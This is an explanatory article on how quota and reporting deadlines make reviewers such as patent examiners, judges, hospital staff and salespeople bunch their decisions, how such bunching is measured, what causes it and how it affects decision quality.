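# End-of-period rushes: how quota deadlines change the timing and quality of reviewers' decisions

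## What is an end-of-period rush, and how is it measured?

An end-of-period rush is a jump in the number of decisions that reviewers finish shortly before the date when their work is counted. Reviewers are people who decide cases one by one, such as patent examiners, police officers, judges, benefit adjudicators and drug regulators. People who supervise AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks) are a newer kind of reviewer, and there is little direct evidence on how these supervisors pace themselves.

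Examiners at the US patent office in the 2000s are a good example of an end-of-period rush. An examiner read an application, searched older patents and publications to see whether the invention was new, and wrote a first action, which was her first decision on the merits (a rejection at this stage was not final). Her output counted toward a quota every two weeks. *Procrastination in the Workplace* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2016) found that examiners typically submitted very little in the first days of the fortnight and gradually more after that, and that 48.3% of about 1.7 million first actions from 2001 to 2012 were dated on the day of a quota deadline. The office changed its bonuses in 2011, and *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) found that the last-day share among senior examiners then fell by about half.

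The patent office calls an end-of-period rush "end-loading," and the end-loading rate is the share of work submitted on the last day of the period. Economists use a broader term, "bunching," for any case in which more decisions fall near a date than an even pace or ordinary seasonality would produce.

### Four kinds of deadline

Not every rush involves a quota. The evidence comes from four settings:

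- A quota period is the stretch of time over which a reviewer's output counts against a target. The examiner's two weeks are one example. She also has a quarterly target, which lets her catch up on fortnights she missed.
- A reporting date is a fixed date on which somebody records or publishes a backlog or output figure, with or without a quota. US federal judges have two a year. On 31 March and 30 September, The Denver Gazette explains, the courts draw up a public list of the civil motions that have sat with each judge for six months or longer.
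- A per-case deadline runs separately for each case from the day it arrives. Since December 2025 Texas courts have generally had 60 days from filing to consider a request to decide a case without trial, as Product Law Perspective (2026) reports. English emergency departments have worked since 2004 to a target of four hours from a patient's arrival.
- An informal deadline is a calendar point that people treat as a cut-off though no rule does. Think of an office that wants its desks clear before Christmas.

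The type of deadline affects how a rush appears in the data. A quota deadline or a reporting date falls on the same day for a whole group of reviewers, so a rush is visible when decisions are plotted by calendar date. A per-case deadline falls at a different time for each case. In English hospitals, for example, rushes to meet the four-hour deadline happen at all times of day, and researchers can see them only by lining patients up by how long they have waited.

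The judges' list has features of both. It is published on the same day for everyone, but a motion starts to count as pending only 30 days after filing and must then stay pending for six months to qualify. A motion can therefore first appear on the list about seven to thirteen months after filing, depending on its filing date, according to *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), a statistical study of these motions.

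### Counting the excess

The simplest baseline is an even pace. Two weeks contain ten working days, so a reviewer working at an even pace would make 10% of their decisions on the last day.

Suppose a reviewer makes 100 decisions in a quota period and dates 45 of them on the last day. An even pace would have given 10, so she has 35 more than expected, or 4.5 times the even share. The other nine days hold 55 decisions where 90 should be, which is about six a day. The general formula is

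excess mass = (observed − expected) / expected

and here it gives (45 − 10) / 10 = 3.5. Zero means no bunching. The result is always one less than the multiple, so "4.5 times the even share" and "an excess mass of 3.5" describe the same reviewer. The real patent figure of 48.3% works out at about 3.8.

Patent analysts also use a quarterly version. Juristat, a company that sells statistics about examiners to patent lawyers, takes the share of an examiner's actions that fall in the last three weeks of a quarter and subtracts 3/13 (about 23%), the share expected if work were spread evenly over the quarter's thirteen weeks. An examiner who completes 30% of her actions in those three weeks scores about 7 percentage points. Juristat's *Examiners Who Procrastinate and How To Keep Them From Derailing Your Practice* covers nearly 8,300 examiners over 2018–2021. Just over half scored 1 point or less,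 and about 8% scored 10 points or more. Some scores were negative, meaning those examiners did less than an even share of their work at the end of the quarter. Because this score is a difference and excess mass is a ratio, a score of 10 points corresponds to an excess mass of only about 0.4.

The Commerce Department's inspector general, Zinser (2014), in *Abuse of USPTO's Telework Program*, instead flagged any examiner who submitted more than half of a quarter's work in its last four weeks, and found that 15–20% of examiners did so in any given quarter. This figure and the 48% measure different things. An examiner who submits everything on the last day of each two-week period has two of her six or seven deadlines in the final four weeks of the quarter, so she submits about 31% of her work then. Someone who worked at a perfectly even pace would also submit 31% in four weeks out of thirteen.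 She would therefore pass the quarterly test, even though she leaves all her submissions to the last day of each period. Frakes and Wasserman likewise criticize the inspector general's reports for overlooking the two-week target.

### A better guess at the expected number

To measure a rush, researchers estimate what the distribution would have looked like with no deadline. They don't compare it with a perfectly even pace because no office works at one. For a per-case deadline, "even" also means little, since nobody expects as many patients to leave hospital in their first minute as in their two-hundredth. The tools come from tax research, where economists study how people and firms respond to sudden changes in tax schedules (Kleven, 2016, *Bunching*).

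Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, applied them to the English four-hour target. They had no usable data from before the target and no untouched hospitals to compare with, because the policy covered the whole country. They took 24.7 million visits from April 2011 to March 2013 and proceeded roughly like this:

1. Sort the visits into ten-minute bins by length of stay, and count the patients in each bin.
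2. Mark off a window around the four-hour point, from 180 to 400 minutes, in which the target might have changed how long people stayed.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts outside the window.
4. Extend the curve through the window and compare it with the real counts.

In symbols, the count in bin j is

c_j = β₀ + β₁w_j + β₂w_j² + … + β₁₀w_j¹⁰ + γ_j + u_j

where w_j is the longest wait in the bin, γ_j is a separate adjustment for each bin inside the window (zero elsewhere) and u_j is the error. Dropping the γ terms leaves the estimated no-target curve. The researchers chose the lower edge of the window by eye. They found the upper edge by trial, moving it until the surplus of patients just before four hours matched the shortage afterwards, since every patient who leaves early has to be missing from somewhere later. On this reckoning the target cut the waits of affected patients by 19 minutes,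 or 8%.

The estimate assumes that the target did not affect patients outside the window. That could easily be false, because doctors might attend first to patients who are about to reach four hours and make people with quick problems wait longer. Gruber and colleagues checked whether new arrivals waited especially long when many other patients were close to the limit. They found no such effect among those who would normally leave within three hours, but they did find it among those likely to stay longer, who fall inside the window.

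*Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* applies a version of the method to judges, which must also correct for natural spikes in rulings when a motion is a multiple of 7, 30 or 365 days old. It estimates the no-deadline curve only from motions with at least 390 days before they could be listed, reasoning that a deadline more than a year away is nearly the same as none. The paper calls the underlying assumption relatively strong.

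### What can imitate a rush

Even a well-measured spike may have a dull explanation.

Weekends and holidays can make a rush look larger than it is. Patent quota periods generally end on a Monday, and in any office Monday is busy compared with the two days before it. Counting only working days helps. If the invented reviewer's 45 decisions were measured against fourteen calendar days, her excess mass would be 5.3 instead of 3.5, entirely because weekends were counted. Comparing deadline Mondays with Mondays in the middle of the period is fairer. A holiday also changes the baseline, since one day off leaves nine working days and raises the even share to 11%.

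Cases may also arrive in surges. If lawyers hurry to file at the end of the month, an office that decides cases promptly will have its own surge soon after, even without a quota. Frakes and Wasserman cite Balasubramanian and colleagues, who found modest month-end spikes in patent filings. Filing surges are a weak explanation for the examiners' rush, because examiners have a large backlog and could always pick up another application. They are a stronger concern for the courts. *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* reports a test of whether filing dates clustered around the list's two cut-offs. The raw dates clustered at the August cut-off, but the clustering disappeared after adjustment.

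The recorded date can also reflect a supervisor's habits, because a junior examiner may finish her work on a Wednesday and then wait until the deadline for the supervisor to approve it. Frakes and Wasserman therefore looked separately at examiners who could sign off their own first actions. Those examiners' last-day share was still nearly 44%, so batch approval by supervisors accounts for only a small part of the spike. The pair's later paper concentrates on senior examiners to avoid the same problem.

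Batch submission is harder to rule out as an explanation for the spikes. Zinser conceded that some examiners may work on several applications bit by bit and then submit them together, which involves no rush. But Frakes and Wasserman point out that about half of first actions come in before the last day, and that the spikes are bigger at the end of a quarter. An examiner who simply submits finished work every two weeks would have no reason to submit more in the last two weeks of the quarter. These arguments count against batching as a complete explanation, though some examiners surely do work this way.

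Records can also be false. Some patent examiners submit work they know is incomplete to get credit for it, then finish it in the next period, so the real work happens after the recorded date. Hospital staff under a four-hour target have a motive to record false times. Gruber and colleagues doubt that this explains the spike they found, because 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12. Hospitals willing to falsify times would presumably have falsified a few more to avoid the penalty.

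### Clustered decisions and worse decisions

That decisions cluster before a deadline is one claim. That the clustered decisions are worse is another, and it needs its own evidence.

A large spike can occur alongside better outcomes, as it did in the English hospitals. The spike at four hours was very large and distorted treatment, with doctors ordering more tests and admitting more patients. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by an estimated 14% among the patients whose waits the target affected, and Gruber and colleagues think the shorter waits were the reason. Emergency medicine is a favourable case because waiting can itself kill people, whereas hurrying a patent decision has no comparable benefit.

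To get that result, the researchers had to account for case mix. Patients who stay longer are more likely to need admission, so when the target moves some of them to just before four hours, the admission rate there rises even if doctors treat everyone as before. They calculated the size of this effect on the assumption that the patients who moved were typical of those who would have stayed past four hours, and counted only the remainder as a real change in treatment. They tested the assumption on traits the target cannot change, such as age. Any bump in average age at four hours must come from the mix of patients, and its size matched the prediction.

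Differences between reviewers cause a similar problem. If careless examiners also tend to finish late, last-day decisions will look worse even if the deadline has no effect on quality. Frakes and Wasserman therefore compare each examiner's last-day decisions with the same examiner's other decisions. This accounts for differences between examiners, but an examiner may still leave a different sort of application until last.

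All of this presupposes some way of telling a good decision from a bad one. The usual measures are these, and none is very good:

- Reversal on appeal. Appeals are expensive, higher courts make mistakes too (as *Six-Month List* (2021) notes), and nobody appeals a decision in their own favour.
- Repeat work, such as a second non-final rejection from a patent examiner, which the office treats as a sign that her first review was inadequate. This misses every error that nobody goes back to fix.
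- Later harm, such as a death after a hospital visit. Serious harm is rare (2% of the English patients died within 30 days) and usually has several causes.
- A second office's verdict. The European Patent Office applies similar standards and spends more on each application, but Frakes and Wasserman could use it for only about a third of their US cases, and European examiners can be wrong as well.
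- The office's own re-checks. Zinser found that patent supervisors could choose whether an error counted against an examiner, and that their database did not show which cases they had checked. The inspector general's office was still calling for stronger quality reviews eleven years later, in the Department of Commerce OIG's *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent…* (2025).

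Whether a deadline appears to affect judges' decisions can depend on the measure used. Law Street Media's *The Two Days of the Year* found that judges' rulings in the last month before the list came out were much like their other rulings. Petkun, in *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance*, found that higher courts more often reversed the rulings most exposed to the list. Both findings can be true, because judges can grant the usual share of motions while deciding more of them wrongly.

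## Why does a periodic target produce a rush?

A quota alone does not explain a rush. Suppose a reviewer must decide 100 cases in ten working days, and each extra case in a day tires her more than the last. If x cases in a day take x²/2 units of effort, then deciding twenty cases today and none tomorrow takes 200 units, while deciding ten on each day takes 100. Her best plan is to decide ten cases every day, for a total of 500 units, and the deadline does not change her pace.

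Frakes and Wasserman's model of patent examiners has roughly the same benchmark. So does *Nudges for Judges* (2021), whose appendix describes a judge who can work on a motion over two periods. If her preferences stay the same, she puts equal effort into both.

A rush therefore needs some further cause. The literature offers about six, and several may be at work in the same office.

### Putting work off

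Present bias means giving extra weight to today's costs, so that a person puts off work she had planned to do today. Economists usually represent it as a factor β that multiplies all later costs and benefits. A β of 1 means there is no bias, while a β of 0.5 means that work tomorrow feels half as bad as the same work today.

Give the reviewer a β of 0.5, and suppose that every morning she expects to spread whatever she leaves evenly over the remaining days. If she has R cases and k days left, counting today, then doing x cases today has a total cost, as she sees it, of

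x²/2 + β(k − 1) × ½[(R − x)/(k − 1)]²

The x²/2 is today's effort and the rest is the shrunken effort of the days to come. The total is smallest when

x = βR / (k − 1 + β)

On the first day that gives 0.5 × 100 / 9.5, or about 5.3 cases, and she plans to do about 10.5 on each of the other nine days. But on the second morning the work in front of her is today's work, and it feels twice as heavy as it did in the plan. She does 5.6 and raises the plan to 11.1 a day. The whole period goes like this:

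| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 14.2 | 28.4 |

She does 28% of the work on the last day, an excess mass of about 1.8. Her total tiredness is about 721 instead of 500, which is 44% more for the same 100 cases. The next morning she has a new quota and drops back to 5.3 cases.

Ordinary impatience, which discounts each day by the same proportion, could not plausibly produce such a rush. To put 28% on the last day, the reviewer would have to give each day's effort 27% less weight than the previous day's, so effort nine days away would count for about 6% as much as today's. Frakes and Wasserman note that their model predicts clustering near the deadline whether or not she foresees her own delays.

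If procrastination caused all the end-loading at the patent office, Frakes and Wasserman's model would imply a present bias of nearly 50%, at the top of the 10–50% range in the earlier studies they cite. In the simpler model above, putting 48% of the work on the last day takes a much stronger bias, with a β of about 0.28. The estimate depends on the model, and something besides procrastination probably contributes to a spike that large.

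### Choosing the order of cases

Task sorting means choosing the order of cases by difficulty. A reviewer who does the long cases first and leaves the quick ones to the end will finish many cases on the last day, even if she works equally hard throughout. Frakes and Wasserman doubt that this explains much of the examiners' spike, because nearly half of all applications would have to be easy enough to fit into one day while the rest filled nine.

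Sorting can also leave hard cases at the end. Frakes and Wasserman consider an examiner who sends off clear cases as soon as she has decided them and holds doubtful ones until the deadline in case she has time for another look. They think it unlikely that anyone would hold back half her work this way, but a milder version seems like normal professional caution. A reviewer who instead avoids hard cases until she runs out of easy ones finishes fewer cases near the deadline, so her habit could make late decisions worse without producing a spike.

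### Catching up

Some people rush because they started slowly for innocent reasons. Frakes and Wasserman describe interviews suggesting that patent filings spike at the end of the month because attorneys spend longer than expected on applications early in the month and then speed up to meet a monthly deadline. An examiner could do the same by giving each application more time than the office allows, but she would probably have to spend about double the official time to produce the spike in the data.

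Bad luck alone produces a mild rush, at least if people respond to it sensibly. Suppose that each of many reviewers loses one of the first nine days at random, to illness or a training course, and spreads the lost work evenly over the remaining days. A reviewer who loses day one then does 11.1 cases a day, while one who loses day nine has to do 20 on day ten. On average, they do about 13 cases on the last day, compared with 28 for the procrastinator. Larger or later setbacks would raise this average.

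Salespeople face a kind of bad luck that reviewers with a backlog don't, because customers may fail to turn up.

### Moving work across the deadline

Many rushes in business shift work from one period to another without changing the total. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturing firms sell more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle, beyond ordinary seasonal variation. Pay for salespeople and executives often doesn't rise in a straight line with revenue, which gives them a reason to cut prices, hurry or delay customers, and vary their own effort.

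Commission scales in software sales can give salespeople a strong incentive to close deals in the same quarter. Managerial Econ's *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019) gives an example in which a salesperson earns 2% on quarterly sales of $100,000, 5% on $500,000, 8% on $1 million and up to 25% on $8 million. If the rate applies to everything she sells in the quarter, closing one $500,000 deal in each of two quarters earns her $50,000 in total, while closing both in the same quarter earns her $80,000. According to the post, rewards that rise ever faster make it worth bunching work, which is the reverse of the benchmark, where costs that rise ever faster make it worth spreading work out.

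Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading software vendor with an accelerating scale of this kind. Its salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would raise their pay, and the resulting mispricing cost the company 6–8% of revenue. The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014) suggests that companies may keep such plans because an experienced sales force would see any replacement as a pay cut.

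In a 2008 study of individual salespeople at an office products company, however, Steenburgh concluded that lump-sum bonuses mostly made people work harder and did little to shift orders between periods. Steenburgh's and Oyer's results could both be right, since a lump-sum bonus and a steadily accelerating commission reward different behaviour. Oyer also used year-end totals for whole firms, which make it hard to separate extra effort from moved orders.

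Reviewers can also hold work over, delaying a finished or nearly finished decision so that it counts in the next period. This appeals most to someone who has already met her target or has no hope of meeting it. Salespeople call it sandbagging. *How Salespeople Game the System* (Gardner, Wong and Butler, 2025), which draws on interviews in several industries, lists it among the common ways of exploiting sales incentives, alongside false data and invented customers.

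Stockpiling is a longer version of the same thing, in which a worker builds up a reserve of nearly finished work and draws on it when a reward is close. Navy recruiters in the 1980s had an opportunity to do this under the Freeman Plan, which gave them points for each enlistment. A recruiter who averaged at least 300 points a month over twelve months could win an award and start a new cycle. *Do Incentives Matter?* (Asch, 1990) followed recruiters from April to August 1986. They generally signed up more people as the date they became eligible for a prize approached, and markedly fewer just after winning one. But recruiters with high past output, who were likely to win anyway, signed up fewer people as the date approached.

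Plain procrastination does not easily explain the drop among likely winners, since it should affect them as much as anyone. They may have eased off because they expected to win. For the others, Asch considered both stockpiling and procrastination. The enlistment counts alone fit either explanation, because they record a willing recruit who was kept waiting until July the same way as one found in July. Her data also came from only one district, Chicago, which was a successful one. The Navy eventually dropped the plan, partly because some recruiters timed contracts to secure their awards instead of meeting the month's needs.

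### Rewards that jump at a threshold

The likely winners point to a more general problem with targets. Suppose a reviewer gets a $1,000 bonus for 100 cases and nothing for 99. Before the period ends she can only guess her final count, say with a standard deviation σ of five cases. One more case is then worth about

1,000 × φ(gap/σ) / σ

where the gap is the distance between her expected count and 100, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. If she is heading for exactly 100, an extra case is worth about $80. If she is heading for 90, it is worth about $11, and for 80 about three cents. A reviewer heading for 110 is also down to $11.

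The uncertainty shrinks as the deadline approaches. With a day to go, σ might be one case, and an extra case would then be worth about $400 to a reviewer heading for exactly 100 and almost nothing to one heading for 90. So a threshold can produce a last-minute rush among perfectly consistent reviewers, but only those close to the target.

Nonfinancial rewards can also give people a reason to rush. Larkin also studied the software vendor's "Sales Club," which rewards the top 10% of salespeople each year with a company-wide email and a gold star on their business cards. After the third quarter, the company tells all salespeople how close they are to qualifying, which gives those near the cut-off a reason to close deals before the year ends. Reviewers who meet a threshold often get nonfinancial rewards too, such as a good appraisal or staying off a public list.

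A reward that rises by the same amount with every case has no threshold for a reviewer to be near. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, showed that under certain assumptions the best scheme is linear in total output, partly because workers who can adjust their behaviour in many ways will exploit a more complicated formula. The assumptions are fairly special (random shocks follow a normal distribution, and the worker's attitude to risk has a particular mathematical form), and the model does not include present bias.

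Suppose the earlier reviewer, whose effort cost is x²/2, has no quota and instead receives 10 units per case at the end of the period. If she is consistent, she does ten cases a day. If she is present-biased, with β = 0.5, she does five every day, so there is no rush but her output is half as large.

### Why offices set deadlines anyway

That lost output is the main argument for having a deadline. Suppose an unpleasant file takes 10 units of effort to finish, and the reviewer loses 1 unit for each day she delays. If her β is 0.5, finishing today feels like a loss of 10 units, while finishing tomorrow feels like a loss of half of 11, or 5.5. She puts it off until tomorrow, when she faces the same choice and puts it off again. After a month she has lost 30 units to avoid a 10-unit job. O'Donoghue and Rabin analysed this pattern of repeated delay in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). With a deadline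 at the end of the fortnight, she would rush to finish at the last minute but still be better off than with no deadline.

People seem to know that they put work off. Ariely and Wertenbroch found in *Procrastination, Deadlines and Performance* (2002) that people will set themselves deadlines with penalties for lateness, and that these improve their work, though not as much as better-chosen deadlines would. Frakes and Wasserman also cite a field experiment in India by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in which data-entry workers could choose between an ordinary piece rate and the same rate with a penalty for missing a target. Many chose the penalty contract, even though it could never pay them more.

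The other argument is that a two-week quota gives reviewers flexibility. A reviewer can spend all Tuesday on one hard case and catch up on Thursday, whereas under a daily quota they would miss Tuesday's target. Frakes and Wasserman point out that closer enforcement would also take up administrators' time and might make the job less attractive to good examiners. They don't claim that the patent office's quota is a mistake.

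A shorter period is an obvious compromise. If the reviewer with β = 0.5 has to decide 50 cases in each of two five-day weeks, her busiest day has about 20 cases instead of 28, and her total effort cost falls from 721 to 645. The last day's share of the cases rises to 41% because each period has fewer days, so judging the change by that share alone would make it look like a failure. Nakajima, Sasaki and Tamura (2020), in *Examining Patent Examiners*, simulated the same change with a model fitted to patent data and found that one-week quotas would cut unsatisfactory first reviews by about 30%. No office has tested this prediction. Asch's *Navy Recruiter Productivity and the Freeman Plan* (1990) also suggested a shorter cycle for the recruiters.

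Deadlines can damage quality even when nobody procrastinates. *Nudges for Judges* models a judge who divides her effort between speed, which her superiors can see, and fairness, which they mostly can't. If effort on one makes effort on the other harder, a stronger reward for speed reduces the effort she puts into fairness. The appendix adds a penalty for carrying a motion past a reporting date. A large enough penalty makes a procrastinating judge finish on time, but her total effort on the motion stays the same or falls, because she no longer works on it in the second period.

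### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what happens after the deadline, what happens when supervision weakens, and which cases reviewers decide last.

| Explanation | Just after the deadline | With less supervision | Cases decided last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Output drops, then climbs slowly | Bigger rush | Ordinary cases that get less time |
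| Task sorting | Output drops if long cases come first | Little change | Easier than usual, or harder if she holds doubtful ones back |
| Catching up | Output returns to its normal pace | Little change | Ordinary cases that get less time |
| Pulling work forward | Output dips, unless there is a backlog to draw on | Little change | Cases that are easy to bring forward |
| Stockpiling | Output dips because the reserve is empty | Little change | Ordinary cases that got full attention |
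| Threshold reward | Output drops among those who just made it and jumps among those who held work over | Little change | Quick cases, for anyone just short of the line |

The dip after the deadline is weak evidence, since nearly every explanation predicts one. Differences in supervision separate the explanations better. Frakes and Wasserman argue that having a boss nearby partly substitutes for self-control, so present bias should do more harm when people work from home, even though their quota and mix of cases stay the same. They acknowledge that working from home also makes it possible to take a whole day off to ski, so even someone without present bias might bunch her work into fewer days. They answer that she would have no reason to choose the last day in particular. That answer is a little too quick, because even slight impatience would tempt her to ski first and work afterwards.

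Present bias should also cause the most delay when the unpleasant part of a job comes first. An examiner has to understand an invention before her first decision on it, and later decisions on the same application can build on that reading, so a procrastinator should put off first decisions more than later ones. If a threshold causes the rush, the rush should be concentrated among people close to their target.

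Timing data alone can't show whether procrastination causes the rush. Nakajima and colleagues point out that a sensible person may wait to keep her options open, and they cite Heidhues and Strack's (2019) formal proof that the pattern of completion times alone cannot reveal how someone weighs the present against the future. They look instead at the quality of the work, and at what happens when a public holiday shortens the period. In the example above, losing one of ten days forces a consistent reviewer to do 11% more on each remaining day. The procrastinator's last day grows only about 6%, from 28.4 cases to 30.0, because she would have done little on the missing day anyway. Holidays should therefore harm the work of consistent reviewers more than the work of procrastinators.

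## What do patent examiners do at the end of a quota period?

The US patent office is a good place to test these explanations because it records the exact date of every decision. Most applications also go through several rounds, so a careless first decision tends to have visible effects on later ones.

### Counts, quotas and signatures

The office measures an examiner's output in "counts." In the 2000s she earned one count for a first action and another for disposing of the application, which usually meant that she allowed it or the applicant abandoned it. Her grade and the complexity of her field determined how many hours she had per application. Most of the hour figures dated from 1976. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Reassess How Examiner Goals, Performance Appraisal Plans, and The Award* (2004) gives the example of an examiner with 20 hours per application,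 who must earn two counts for every 20 hours of examining. In a fortnight with 60 hours of examining and 20 hours of training, she needs six counts.

An examiner reports her own examining hours, which gives her some control over her quota. Steckler, the patent office's chief administrative officer, reports in *Abuse of Telework Program at USPTO* that 35 of 49 supervisors thought some examiners waited until the end of the two-week period to see how many counts they had, then claimed hours to match.

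An examiner who keeps missing her quota can lose her job, and one who wants a promotion usually has to exceed it. Bonuses started at 110% of the goal. Examiners told the inspector general's staff that they decided how much to produce based on the award they wanted, and that they could do more but had no reason to. Nakajima and colleagues cite figures from the early 2000s showing that 51% of examiners finished the year at 110–119% of their goal and only 8% did better. Many examiners therefore faced a nearby bonus threshold as well as a deadline.

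Patent examiners never ran out of applications. In 2003 the patent office received about 333,000 new ones and issued about 283,000 first actions, and its backlog had grown from 208,000 to 457,000 in five years.

Junior examiners need a supervisor or senior colleague to approve their decisions. At grade GS-13 on the federal pay scale, an examiner can earn the right to sign her own non-final decisions, and at GS-14 she generally signs all her decisions herself. In June 2014, 3,342 of the patent office's 7,986 examiners had full signing authority and another 539 had partial authority, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Strengthen Patent Quality Assurance Practices* (2015). Supervisors had to review only four of each examiner's decisions in depth each year, and an examiner with errors in three-quarters of the reviewed cases could still be rated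 "fully successful."

### Half the first actions on one day

Frakes and Wasserman collected the public records of nearly 2 million applications filed between March 2001 and July 2012. A plot of first actions by date in 2010 has 26 evenly spaced spikes, one for each fortnight. The spikes grow as the end of the quarter approaches.

An examiner who has six first actions due and follows the average pattern submits about three of them on the last day. At ten hours per count, that is nominally 30 hours of work, though she may have done some of it earlier.

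The rush weakens in later rounds. On the last day, examiners complete 48% of their first actions, 35% of their second actions and 11% of their third actions, the last of which is close to an even pace. The extra clustering at the end of the quarter also mostly disappears by the second round. Frakes and Wasserman take this as a sign of procrastination, which should delay first decisions the most.

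The rules on counts may explain part of the drop. Before 2010, a final rejection earned no count by itself, so an examiner had less reason to rush to issue one before the deadline. This explanation fits third actions less well, because the office may treat them as new first actions when they follow a request for continued examination, as they usually do. Such a request lets an applicant continue after a final rejection.

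### Why a hurried examiner rejects

Examiners allow only 11.4% of applications at the first action. The averages imply that this share is about 17% for applications decided earlier in the period and about 6% for those decided on the last day.

The careful version of this comparison is a regression that can be written roughly as

allowed = aᵢ + yₜ + b × (last day) + controls + error

where aᵢ is a separate constant for each examiner, yₜ is one for each year, and "last day" is 1 if the first action fell on the deadline and 0 otherwise. The constant aᵢ makes b a comparison of each examiner with herself. The controls include her grade and experience, the field of technology and the size of the applicant. The raw gap is 10.8 percentage points, and b comes out at 10.4 points, so differences between examiners explain almost none of it.

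Frakes and Wasserman call this a drop of nearly 87%, because they divide the gap by the average for all first actions. The drop is about 65% relative to the rate on other days. Their 2024 paper describes last-day applications as roughly 90% more likely to be rejected, which is easy to misread because the rejection rate rises from about 83% to 94%, an increase of 13%.

It may seem odd that a hurried examiner would reject more, since a rejection needs reasons and an allowance does not. Frakes and Wasserman explain it roughly like this:

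1. On the last day she has several applications left and too little time to search the older patents and publications properly for each one.
2. She needs to submit a decision on each of them to get her counts.
3. If she allows an application, the decision is final. She can't correct a mistake later, and it may damage her performance review.
4. If she rejects it, the decision is not final. She gets the same credit for the first action, and the application comes back to her when the applicant replies, so she can do the search then.

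Patent lawyers call the result a shotgun rejection, a hasty, weakly reasoned rejection that the applicant can easily overcome. For instance, an examiner might reject an invention as old because of a scientific article that does not describe it, and the applicant replies by pointing this out.

The old rules on counts make the pattern more surprising. An allowance at the first action seems to earn both counts at once, because it also disposes of the application. An examiner who cared only about her quota should therefore rush to issue allowances. Either examiners are very wary of allowing an application by mistake, or the applications they decide on the last day differ from the rest to begin with.

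The gap also grows with the share of first actions an examiner submits on the last day. The estimates imply a gap of about 4 points when that share is 20% and about 17 points when it is 80%. This could be because a bigger pile leads to hastier rejections, or because examiners send off obvious allowances as they find them and keep everything else for the last day.

### What happens to the application afterwards

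If many last-day rejections are hasty, those applications should have more problems later but reach much the same final outcomes as others. Frakes and Wasserman broadly found this pattern. The comparisons below are again between decisions by the same examiner.

| Outcome | Average | Difference if the first action came on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed at the first action | 11.4% | −10.4 points |
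| Second non-final rejection | 16.5% | +1.4 points |
| Request for continued examination | 23.2% | +2.4 points |
| Length of examination | 1,129 days | +49 days |
| Allowed in the end | 71.3% | −1.8 points |
| US patent also allowed in both Europe and Japan | 44.6% | −0.6 points |

For every 100 applications decided on the last day, about ten fewer get an immediate allowance, but only about two fewer eventually get a patent. Even that small difference may come from the delay, since applicants are more likely to give up when an examination takes longer.

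The ten extra rejections lead to only one or two more second non-final rejections, in which the examiner in effect admits that the first review was poor. That is surprisingly few if all ten were careless. But this measure doesn't count weak rejections that applicants overcome in the next round without the examiner issuing another.

The first rejection may have been justified even if the application is eventually allowed. Applicants often respond to a rejection by narrowing their claims, which define what the patent will cover. An applicant who first asked for too much may therefore get a narrower patent, and in the data this case looks the same as one in which the applicant overcame a bad rejection.

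The foreign comparison covers only US patents whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan. If last-day first actions led to many bad patents, the foreign offices should reject noticeably more of the matching applications. A difference of 0.6 points suggests that the rush mainly causes delay, at least for inventions important enough to file in three places.

Frakes and Wasserman also estimate that the rush may have contributed as much as 17% of the growth in the backlog. About half of 500,000 applications a year take 50 days longer, which adds up to roughly 12 million days. The average application takes 1,128 days, so they treat this delay as equivalent to about 11,000 unprocessed applications a year. The backlog was growing by about 66,000 applications a year, so 11,000 is about a sixth of the growth.

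This calculation is unreliable. An examiner spends perhaps 20 hours on an application, so nearly all of the 1,128 days is waiting, which takes none of her time. The backlog grows when examiners have extra work. The figures in the table imply roughly 6,000 additional requests for continued examination and 3,000 additional second non-final rejections a year. These mostly take less work than a full examination, so the rush probably accounts for less than 17% of the growth.

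### What supervisors saw

The patent office had investigated end-loading before Frakes and Wasserman wrote about it. In 2012 the inspector general received four complaints about the office, including one that examiners could go from unacceptable performance to award level in two weeks by doing five to ten times their production goal. The office looked into the complaints itself. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, the patent office submitted a 16-page memo in July 2013, and the inspector general later learned of an earlier 32-page version with much more detail. Steckler's memo is the longer version, which Frakes and Wasserman cite as an inspector general's report.

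Steckler found that about 20% of examiners did at least half of their work for the last quarter of fiscal 2012 in its final four weeks, up from 12.5% in the same quarter of 2007. About 5% did at least 70% of their work for the 2012 quarter in those four weeks. The rise between 2007 and 2012 is hard to reconcile with the fall in last-day submissions after the 2011 bonus change, although the measures differ and that fall was among senior examiners.

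The technology directors, who manage the supervisors, had guessed that only 5–10% of examiners end-loaded. More than 90% of the directors thought end-loading harmed the quality of the work, as did 71% of supervisors. Steckler concluded that many examiners were not working for long stretches early in the quarter. The submission dates can't establish that, since examiners who worked steadily but submitted in batches would produce the same pattern.

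Supervisors also rushed at the deadline. One told the investigators that the pressure to approve work then left too little time to review it. Another said that most supervisors had the means to deal with poor work but were too overwhelmed to use them. The rush may therefore weaken the check on junior examiners' decisions when those decisions most need it. Frakes and Wasserman's comparison doesn't separate hasty work by examiners from hasty approval by supervisors.

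The memo also describes an examiner who submitted nine incomplete decisions at the end of fiscal 2011 to avoid a performance warning, a practice the office calls "mortgaging." She also regularly end-loaded, and served a ten-day suspension. Between October 2008 and August 2014, the office received allegations of mortgaging against 121 examiners, more than half of them in the last eleven months of that period. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General could not tell whether mortgaging had become more common or supervisors had started looking harder for it.

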